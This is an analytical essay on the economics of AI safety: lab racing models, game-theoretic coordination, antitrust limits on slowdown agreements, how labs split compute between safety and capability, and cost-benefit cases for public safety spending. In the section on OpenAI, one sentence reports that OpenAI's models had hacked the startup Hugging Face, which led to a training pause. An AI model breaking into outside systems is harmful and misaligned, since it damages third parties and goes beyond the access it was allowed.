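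Jensen and colleagues find that when two identical labs compete, more expensive computing power makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Here θ measures how strongly higher performance reduces safety, while α and β measure how much additional computing power improves safety and performance, respectively. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the cutoff is 1, and each lab starts with a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, or odds of 9 to 1. Cheaper chips then lead each lab to use four times as much computing power for both safety and performance, which doubles performance. If θ is 2, the additional safety work doubles the odds but the higher performance divides them by four, so they fall to 4.5 to 1, an 82% chance. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise to about 12.7 to 1, a 93% chance.

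A government considering a tax on chips would therefore need to know θ. Canale's results for false answers and risky attitudes suggest that θ may differ between kinds of fault.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that extra resources can raise or lower the risk, but in their model the number of firms determines which. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, and it makes AGI safer below the critical market size and more dangerous above it.

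Extra resources can change how firms divide money between speed and safety, likely because they make the arrival date matter less to each firm's decision. Suppose one firm could slow the whole industry by 10%. That would delay AGI by about a year if it were ten years away, but by only about half a year if richer firms could build it in five. When success is worth having, wanting it sooner is a reason to favour speed, so the firm puts more into safety as that reason weakens. When success has a negative value, wanting to postpone it is a reason for caution, so the firm shifts towards speed as that reason weakens.

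Dziuda proposes both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Restricting computing power in a market with few firms could backfire by taking away money they would have spent on safety, while extra subsidies would be a mistake in a crowded market.

Another proposal is a publicly funded lab that puts safety before speed. UChicago Harris reports that such a lab could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private labs to be more careful, and that Switzerland is pursuing a similar model. Jensen and colleagues' results suggest that the lab could do harm if the government commits to it only partly. A small subsidy to one lab can intensify the race, while a very large one makes a safe outcome almost certain because the other labs can no longer compete. Subsidising a lab that expects safety to be much harder to achieve than its rivals do usually helps, but subsidising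 one that expects it to be only somewhat harder often reduces safety. A public lab would have to keep expecting safety to be hard even after politicians began asking why it was behind.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who favour racing often say that restraint is hopeless because each side will race whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents this reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma and rejects it, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race and partly because its benefits may be smaller than they look. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay for a general audience, argues that the comparison is wrong.

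Whether the objection is right depends on what a lab would gain by racing after its rival had stopped. In the case above, with a prize of 100, a risk of 20% and a private loss of 500, suppose both labs have stopped. There is then no risk and no prize, so each lab's payoff is 0. A lab that restarted alone would win for certain if no catastrophe occurred, but its expected payoff would be −20, so it prefers to stay stopped. If its rival were racing, it would join in, because its expected payoff would be −60 if it raced and −100 if it didn't. It is therefore a stable outcome for both labs to stop, and also for both to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other.

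In this game, restarting alone is a mistake whenever the expected loss exceeds the expected prize. That happens when the private loss is above 400, and the game is then a stag hunt. Between 200 and 400, it is a prisoner's dilemma again. Below 200, it is neither, because both labs would rather race together than stop together. If a lab would lose nine times as much in a catastrophe as it would gain by winning, any risk above 10% makes the game a stag hunt. Tan's cancellation is compatible with this result, because the loss cancels only when the rival is going to race anyway, and a lab that races after everyone else has stopped creates a risk that would not otherwise exist.

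The objection can also hold when labs slow down without stopping. In the first example, each lab's shift to safety reduced the risk by four points. Suppose instead that most of the danger comes from the less careful lab, so that the risk falls from 20% to only 18% if one lab shifts, but to 12% if both do. A lab will now shift alone only if its private loss exceeds 360, but it will follow a rival that has shifted if the loss exceeds about 87. Between those values, each lab prefers to match the other, and reliable information about the rival could be enough to slow both down.

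*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines how good that information has to be. In its model, two firms develop a technology until each decides to stop for good, and the risk of disaster ends only when both have stopped. Each firm compares how fast further development would raise its profits with how fast it would add risk. If another month would raise all its future profits by 3% at a 2% risk of disaster, the firm continues, but at a 4% risk it prefers to stop as long as its rival stops too.

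If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, the race ends no later than the point where a firm would stop if its rival stood still. If detection is slow, racing until disaster can become stable, because a firm that stopped would spend too long falling behind before its rival noticed and followed. Faster detection ends the race, but it gives each firm some reason to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. The firms also race until disaster if both think it likely enough that the other would never stop, even though each would rather stop.

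Fudenberg and Koh quote Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Their statements fit a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma equally well, since players in both games prefer joint restraint to a joint race. To tell the games apart, it would help more to know whether either lab would keep its word after seeing that its rivals had stopped. Amodei doubted that the labs could enforce an agreement, and enforcement matters most if they would be tempted to break it.

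Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, also warn against assuming that there is a race. A late entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and the advantage of being first may be small. If it is, labs have less reason to trade safety for speed, whichever game describes their competition.

### Promises that bind every lab

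Askell and colleagues list conditions that make cooperation easier, and the two-lab example shows how they combine. With a private loss of 100, each lab's payoff rises from 20 to 32 if both shift money from speed to safety. A lab that shifts alone loses 2.4, and a lab that cheats on a joint shift gains 2.4. A penalty of 2.5 for favouring speed would outweigh either amount and make both labs shift, and each would gain 12, five times what it could gain by cheating. In this example, cooperation fails because there is no one to detect cheating and collect the penalty, not because the sacrifice is too large.

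Labs could also reduce the temptation by agreeing to share the prize. If the winner had to give the loser 40 of the 100, each lab in the example would shift to safety even with no private loss. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that when no lab has a clear lead, such an agreement can in theory guarantee full safety and raise every firm's expected payoff. The labs must sign before they know who will win, and must trust that the winner will pay.

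A promise by one lab achieves less. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment to safety can lead rivals to slow down too. In the original two-lab example, such a commitment would have no effect on the rival, which prefers speed either way. Gan's model gives a result between these two, in which rivals slow only part of the way when one lab adopts the pace that would be best for all of them.

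Gan quantifies the difference using a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Three labs take AI from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field. When they race, each devotes half its computing power to capability research and 5% to safety, and the transition takes 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff, the transition would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%. Requiring every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, without limiting speed, would reduce the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6%.

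Gan stresses that these are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan attributes most of the labs' excess speed to the contest for the prize, but that conclusion follows partly from how the model was built, because Gan assumes the racing speed and then sets the strength of the contest to whatever level produces it. The large gap between limiting speed and funding safety also depends on the assumption that safety knowledge accumulates over time even when no lab spends more on it.

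In Gan's model, if all labs published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated, even without a rule. In practice, labs publish late and selectively, and foreign rivals would also read the results.

Voluntary commitments have so far been weak. Nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds at which their models would require caution, then moved them under competitive pressure, according to Gan's opinion article in The Business Times, *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that it contains no penalties and no limit on speed. The audits may improve safety work, but the accord does not reduce what a lab gains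 by speeding up.

### The antitrust obstacle

An agreement between competitors to slow down can look much like a cartel. In the two-lab example, both labs' expected profits rise if they shift to safety together, and customers may wait longer for better products. The agreement differs from an ordinary cartel only if the public gains more from the lower risk than customers lose from the delay, and a court would find that hard to measure.

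In September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on companies and the government to "pace the frontier", and The Business Times reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly expressed support. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement to slow development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let the labs discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

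Both positions make sense if they concern different kinds of cooperation. Labs can improve their own testing without a waiver, and they can share a method for finding faults without agreeing on how fast to develop. A joint limit on speed reduces risk most in Gan's model, but it is also the kind of agreement most exposed to a lawsuit.

A law covering every lab would make a private agreement unnecessary. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, quotes Amodei saying he prefers this route because it would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate. The article argues that the result would still be a cartel, since established companies can afford to comply with heavy regulation and new ones cannot. That danger is real, but it depends on how lawmakers write the rule. A limit that applies only to the few labs with the most computing power would slow the leaders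 and let smaller companies catch up, though each one that did would add another competitor to the race.

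## What safety research costs a lab, and how much labs spend

A lab that does more safety work has to take computing power from other uses, such as answering customers' questions or training the next model. The value of what the lab gives up, called the opportunity cost, can exceed the price of the chips and electricity. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports from Anthropic's share-sale filing that the company spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. Moving 1% of that to safety research would cost about $56 million a quarter. Anthropic also told investors that demand for its computing power had historically exceeded supply, so customers might well have paid more than that to use the same chips.

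### Three uses for the same chips

Gan's paper, a companion to the race model described earlier, considers a single lab and a regulator that decides how the lab divides its computing power. The lab can use that power to serve customers, make stronger models (capability research) or make models less likely to cause harm (safety research). The baseline keeps the race model's shares of 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research, and gives the other 45% to customers. Gan assumed these shares rather than taking them from any lab's accounts.

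The scenario is also the same: AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The lab's total computing power doubles every six months, so a fixed share is a growing amount. Three formulas drive the results:

- speed of capability research = productivity of the current model × √(computing power spent on capability research)
- speed of safety learning, relative to the baseline = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)
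- danger per month = (danger from using the current model + danger from training a stronger one) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Because of the square roots, extra computing power has diminishing returns. Halving the share for capability research delays the finish only from month 18 to month 22. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, partly because half of the baseline learning needs no dedicated computing power. The lab might get that half from studying models already in use.

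Danger here means the risk of humans irreversibly losing control of AI. A model in use could cause harm in any month, while the risk from training a stronger model doesn't depend on how long training takes. Slowing down therefore prolongs the danger from use without changing the danger from training. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers by the same proportion. At the baseline rate of learning, eight months of safety research halves the danger in every later month.

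The regulator tries to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible within two limits. No capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival could overtake the lab, and a service budget caps how much value customers may lose. The value customers get rises with the square root of the computing power serving them, so removing 22% of the computing power reduces that value by only 11.5%.

In Gan's main results, the budget is 11.5% of what customers would receive over the 18 months at full speed, or about two months of average service. That budget allows the lab to cut customers' share from 45% to 35.2% for the whole period and raise the safety share from 5% to 14.8%.

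### Who should give up the computing power

If a lab moves chips from serving customers to safety research, customers lose services immediately, but new capabilities still arrive on time. If the chips come from capability research instead, customers keep their current service but wait longer for better models. This delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives. It also postpones the point when capability research is finished and its chips can serve customers.

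The size of the gain depends on how many of the freed chips customers can use. Anthropic told investors that it may be left with unsuitable infrastructure if its needs change, and Gan suggests that this could happen to chips set up for training. The table shows the effect of raising safety research's share of computing power by one percentage point from 14.8%, both when customers can use all of the freed chips and when they can use none. Gan's results are rescaled so that the result of taking the point from customers equals 100.

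| Where the extra point comes from | Danger removed | Services lost |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 | 100 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the freed chips | 125 | 168 |
| Capability research, if customers can never use more than 45% of the lab's chips | 125 | 94 |

Taking the point from capability research removes 25% more danger than taking it from customers, so it is the better choice as long as customers lose less than 125 from the delay. Their loss reaches 125 when they can use 63.5% of the lab's computing power after capability research ends. The lab should therefore take the chips from capability research if customers' later share will be below 63.5%, and from customers if it will be higher, because the loss from finishing late would then outweigh the extra reduction in danger.

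This threshold rises with the service budget, because each additional chip taken from customers hurts them more than the last. When the budget is above about 30%, taking chips from capability research does less harm than taking them from customers, even if customers could use every chip freed from that research.

A lab that already spends most of its computing power on capability research loses less time for each percentage point it takes from that research. At the 11.5% budget, Gan finds that a lab should always take the chips from capability research if its share of the total is above 64%, and always from serving customers if capability research has less than 42%.

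Anthropic's filing implies that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of its computing costs in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The other 73% or more in 2026 went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Gan concludes from these accounts that extra safety work should come from slowing capability research. But if free users and internal use accounted for more than about nine percentage points of that 73%, research could be below the 64% cutoff for this conclusion.

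The answer also depends on how quickly customers' benefit from extra computing power levels off. If the benefit rose with the fourth root of computing power instead of the square root, the chips should come from capability research in every case. If it levelled off more slowly, with the three-quarters power, they should always come from customers. Gan treats this as a choice about how to value services and does not estimate it. Short-run data on how buyers respond to prices suggest that the benefit levels off quickly, which favours taking the chips from capability research, though buyers may respond more over longer periods.

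### What the extra safety work buys

In the scenario, a constant safety share of 14.8% lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the work early lowers it to 51% with the same loss to customers. Under the best schedule Gan found, safety research starts with more than a third of all computing power and returns to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Early work helps more because the knowledge protects against everything that follows, and because customers lose less while the lab has fewer chips and weaker models to offer. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, this approach lowers it to 14%.

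These are results of a scenario, not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, where the group suggests that limits based on risk assessments could reduce it to around 40%. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause would achieve the same reduction, and set the productivity of safety research to match.

The model therefore cannot be used to test whether safety research works that well. If safety research were only a quarter as productive and the underlying danger were the same, the probability of catastrophe at full speed would be 97.9%, and nearly tripling the safety share would lower it only to 96.8%. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses the best experts. If the danger continued at full strength, the probability would be above 99% with the same safety share.

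### What OpenAI promised and spent

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to research on aligning superintelligence, spread over four years. The pledge did not cover chips that OpenAI acquired later, so it would be a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, 20% of the original amount would be 1.25% of the total after four years.

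The team that was to do this research did not last that long. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (digidai, 2026) reports that the team's leader, Jan Leike, resigned in 2024, when the team was less than a year old, and that OpenAI then dissolved it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing resources. According to digidai, OpenAI was diverting those resources to training commercial models. Leike's complaint is good evidence that the pledge did not protect the team from competing demands, but it does not show how much of the 20% the team received.

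In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers, which is a different measure from the company's earlier figure. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the added cost, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* gives the same definition but then treats the 20% as a fifth of an entire computing cluster. If the monitored work uses 25 of every 100 chips, monitoring it takes only five more. Even if OpenAI monitored everything, the system would use a sixth of the total, because 20 extra chips for every 100 make 120. The monitoring also costs time. When it raises an alert, OpenAI halts the process unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm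 was false.

OpenAI paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. It had found that its models had hacked the AI startup Hugging Face, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

A lab loses more by moving chips away from capability research when AI does much of that research, because it gives up some of its AI agents' labour as well as training runs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how the company's models were driving research progress. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, OpenAI's researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for every day they worked themselves.

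OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nevertheless argued in an essay published the same day that labs could not responsibly continue at full speed for much longer. He called for voluntary slowdowns and mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier.

### Anthropic's 6% and its training delay

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how it divides its computing power. In the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work. For research driven by AI itself, the share was about 12%, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. When work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so its safety figures are conservative, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads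 a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*.

News organisations interpreted these figures differently. Ghaffary and Scripps News reported that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". But Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the oversight of AI agents separately from the division of computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) takes the 12% to be the share of research computing power that AI-driven projects used. If so, the 12% would not measure safety spending. The 6% is more reliable because the accounts that separate the two figures agree on it, but it is based on best-effort labels for a single week.

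Safety research accounted for less than 6% of Anthropic's total computing costs. Gan cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that research and development took about 60% of those costs in 2025. If that share was the same in July 2026, safety research accounted for about 3.6% of the total, or roughly $200 million a quarter at Anthropic's latest rate of spending.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the initial training of its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

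Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. The first group came mainly from teams that train models and teams that run them. In Gan's terms, Anthropic was therefore taking staff from both capability research and customer service.

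Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a 12-week delay would have in 2025.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem alarmed. The rise is weak evidence that the delay cost Anthropic little, because the company had been listed for less than two weeks and share prices move for many reasons.

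Some of this work also benefits Anthropic directly. Its new high-security computing clusters make it harder for hackers to steal its models and research methods, which are among its most valuable assets. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing, but says it does not always do so.

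### Why the percentages are hard to compare

| Figure | What it covers | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20%, 2023 | Promised research on aligning superintelligence | Computing power secured by July 2023, spread over four years |
| OpenAI's 20%, 2026 | Monitoring | Computing power used by the monitored work, added on top |
| Anthropic's 6%, 2026 | Safety work | Computing power for AI research and development in one week |

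Safety compute is the computing power a company uses for safety research, testing and monitoring, which have different purposes. Research might produce a way to find hidden faults in any model. Testing shows whether a particular model has them, and monitoring catches bad behaviour while a model runs. Monitoring takes more compute as a lab uses more agents, so a lab that doubled its agents could report much more safety compute without learning anything about making its next model safer. A lab that found a way to monitor with less compute would report less, and so would appear to care less about safety.

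Labs do not keep the accounts needed for a fair comparison. In its filing, Anthropic described its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it plans as a whole rather than task by task. The share of computing power used for safety also leaves out staff, so moving more than 100 people to safety work might hardly change a lab's percentage.

### Minimum shares for safety

Several researchers want governments or companies to set a minimum share of resources for safety. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. The AI Futures Project suggests that the US government require labs to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research.

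The gap between the two proposals is larger than it looks from their percentages. If a lab spends 60% of its computing power on research, giving a third of that to safety would use 20% of the total and leave 40% for capability research. The AI Futures Project's minimums would leave capability research with 5%. Under Gan's formula, cutting capability research's share from 50% to 5% would slow it to about a third of its speed at any given level of capability and total computing power. The AI Futures Project intends this, because its main aim is to slow AI development.

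The main difficulty with a quota, as with a tax credit, is telling safety work from capability research, and the AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two. Anthropic, which had no quota to meet, counted evenly mixed work as capability research, but a lab with a quota would have reason to count it as safety work.

The group proposes making labs publish the code and results of any work that counts towards the minimum. A lab that used this computing power to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors, so auditors would mainly need to check that it had published everything. But labs would be reluctant to use their best models and methods in experiments they had to publish, which could make the research less relevant to the systems that matter most. The proposal therefore lets labs withhold some details, such as code that reveals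 a model's design, if auditors approve. Labs could also meet the requirement by donating computing power to safety nonprofits.

The minimum for customers has a loophole too. A lab could have an outside company use the lab's models to generate training data, then buy the data. The AI Futures Project would stop labs from buying AI-generated data or training on what customers do with the labs' models.

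Gan tested how much it matters if a regulator sets fixed shares before knowing how safety research works. If safety work does not advance capability, uncertainty about its productivity hardly affects the best choice. At the 11.5% budget, the regulator's rule keeps the probability of catastrophe within 0.15 percentage points of the lowest that fixed shares could achieve. If safety work does advance capability, the gap can reach 5.9 points, because better models reach customers sooner and a given safety share costs them less than the regulator expected. The regulator could therefore have required more safety work within the same budget.

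The proposals also disagree about timing. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety minimum of about 5% and raise it to perhaps 25% once the publication rules worked. The starting figure is low enough to do little harm if labs spent it all on capability research. The project also argues that extra time is most valuable late in the transition, when more capable AI can help with safety research. In Gan's best schedules, the safety share starts high and then falls.

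The disagreement depends largely on how much better AI becomes at safety research as it improves. In Gan's model, it could make sense for safety's share to grow relative to customers' only if safety research becomes more than three times as productive over the transition. The AI Futures Project also recommends a trial minimum of 5% to 20% now. That would give regulators time to fix the publication rules before the early months, when labs should do the most safety work according to Gan's model.

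## The public cost-benefit case for spending on AI safety

A minimum share for safety determines how a lab divides its computing power, but a government also has to decide how much the country should spend on reducing the danger from AI. Unlike a lab, a government has reason to count the harm to outsiders. Agencies in the United States and Europe already weigh deaths against money when they set safety and environmental rules.

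### What a small reduction in risk is worth

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die this year. Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life. It is the sum of small payments for small reductions in risk, so it does not measure what anyone would pay to avoid certain death.

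Agencies estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or by observing what they do. For example, employers have to pay more for dangerous work, and some customers pay extra for bicycle helmets and smoke alarms. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley) reports that the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Agencies also discount future benefits. At a rate of 7% a year, a life saved in ten years counts for about half as much as a life saved today.

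### A rule for how much to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applied this method to the chance that AI kills everyone. Jones, a Stanford economist, started from Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of people. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year.

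That is the value of removing the whole risk, and a government also needs to know how much risk its money removes. In Jones's model, a typical person divides an income y between consumption, c, and safety spending, x. A catastrophe may happen once, at the end of the period, with a probability δ(x) that falls as safety spending rises. If it doesn't happen, the person enjoys the rest of a life worth V. The person chooses x to maximise

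u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

where u is the satisfaction from consumption now and β discounts the future. At the best level of spending, the last dollar costs as much satisfaction today as it adds in expected future life, so u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)c turns this into a rule:

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is measured in years of consumption.

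Jones first assumes deliberately low numbers. A 1% increase in spending cuts the risk by 0.01% of its size, so effectiveness is 0.01. Jones sets the risk at 1% and values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average US consumption at $56,000 a year. The rule then gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

Dollar figures give the same result. Spending 1.8% of $56,000 costs each person about $1,000, and raising that by 1% costs another $10. The increase lowers the 1% risk by one in a million, which is worth a millionth of $10 million, or $10. At this level of spending, the benefit of a small increase therefore just covers its cost.

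### Where the larger figures come from

For a fuller estimate, Jones assumes that part of the risk can't be removed at any level of spending, and that each further dollar removes a constant proportion of the removable risk that remains. At baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years and half of it is removable. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the total risk to 0.75%. Even so, the best budget in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects this budget.

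| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
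| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the value of each assumption at random from a range, such as 0% to 2% for the initial risk. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. Zero is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. In the baseline case, where the risk is 1%, the first dollar returns roughly $3 by Jones's approximation. If the risk were 0.1%, it would return 30 cents.

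The total cost of these large budgets exceeds their total benefit. Spending 15.8% of $56,000 a year for ten years costs a person about $88,000 and reduces the risk of death by a third of a percentage point. Jones values the life remaining after ten years at $7.5 million, so the reduction is worth only about $25,000. The model expresses the value of life in years of consumption, but it counts ten years of safety spending as if it cost the same as one year.

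Counting all ten years has the same effect on the best budget as dividing the risk by ten. The best budget at baseline would then be zero, and a 5% risk would justify spending 8.3% of GDP a year, the figure the table gives for a 0.5% risk. The simple rule's $1,000 per person is also a total rather than an annual amount. For the whole United States it comes to about $340 billion, or $34 billion a year over ten years, which is roughly 0.1% of GDP.

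Jones presented the same calibration and results in August 2025. The paper is now a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a volume edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2026). In that version, Jones assumes the danger could arrive over "the next decade or two" instead of one decade, and still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones put that at more than $310 billion a year and said that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". Even $34 billion a year would be about 40 times what Anthropic's safety computing appears to cost, so the claim that spending should be much higher is better supported than the $310 billion figure.

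### A case that needs only people alive today

Some advocates of preventing catastrophes argue that losing all future generations would be an overwhelming loss because so many people might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think a democracy can't base its policy on this argument, since it implies that a government should demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for a minuscule reduction in the risk, and voters would not accept that. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

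Their example is a ten-year US programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, costing at most $400 billion. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and judge that the programme would lower its probability by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation has four steps:

1. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, a catastrophe would kill each American with a probability of at least 5/9, so the programme lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
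2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, so the programme passes the test without counting anyone born later. With the official central values and a reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

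This supports AI safety spending less directly than it seems to, because most of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs is for biological defence and at most $10 billion is for work on AI safety and governance. The 0.1-point reduction in risk is an estimate for the whole programme, defended as a plausible judgement. But on the cautious values above, the $10 billion is well spent if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by only about 1 in 65,000.

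The case also weakens as spending grows, because safety measures make one another less valuable. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10% chance that an engineered germ escapes and a 10% chance that an escape becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. A measure that halves either chance cuts the total risk by half a percentage point on its own, but by only a quarter of a point if another such measure is already in place. A good return on the first $10 billion is therefore weak evidence of a good return on $300 billion.

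### How large is the risk?

Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The economist Danial Lashkari cites critics of the survey in his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. One of them, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects that many of its questions assume AI is an existential danger. The wording of a question can also change the answer. Shulman and Thornley call their own AI estimates the most speculative of the three.

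Other economists doubt the reasoning behind the risk. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people without asking what it would gain. Gans, in *i think we will be ok*, argues that an AI would kill people only if they threatened its existence, and that people won't threaten something so valuable to them. Even if this is right, a terrorist could still use AI to design a virus, a danger that Gans thinks deserves more attention.

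The usual reply, that the case does not need a precise figure, works for cheap measures that clearly reduce the risk but not for a budget of several percent of GDP. Jones told Gilson that even a 1% risk would justify economically large action. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, however, optimal spending is zero at a 1% risk and 8.3% of GDP at a 5% risk. Uncertainty can also be a reason to spend more. Lashkari notes that a government averse to unknown odds might plan for the worst plausible estimate instead of the average one.

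Agencies derive the value of a statistical life from risks that people face separately, such as a fall at work. Many people would consider human extinction worse than the same number of separate deaths. If they are right, calculations based on this value understate the harm of extinction.

### What would the next dollar buy?

Nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, and the two analyses imply very different answers. If the formula in Jones's baseline is right, the first $10 billion would lower the risk by roughly 1 in 900,000. At that rate, Shulman and Thornley's AI spending would not pass their cost-benefit test, which requires a reduction about 14 times as large.

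The best argument for the more hopeful view is that the first money spent will probably go to the best projects. Shulman and Thornley put worldwide spending on preventing an AI catastrophe at less than $100 million a year when they wrote, so they expected many good projects to be unfunded. Jones's formula doesn't account for this, because it treats the first billion dollars as hardly more effective than the fiftieth. But Anthropic's safety computing alone now appears to cost more than $100 million a quarter, so some of those projects may already have funding.

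Some spending might do harm. A commenter on *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. If such accusations are right, a larger budget could raise the risk unless the funder can tell which projects are harmful.

Better evidence about effectiveness is therefore valuable in itself. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a regulator that wants to limit both the monthly danger and how long AI is delayed. It can guarantee both limits only if it knows the lowest productivity that safety research might have. Stronger evidence about that minimum also lowers the cost to customers, because the regulator no longer has to prepare for the worst case.

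### Money can grow faster than the number of researchers

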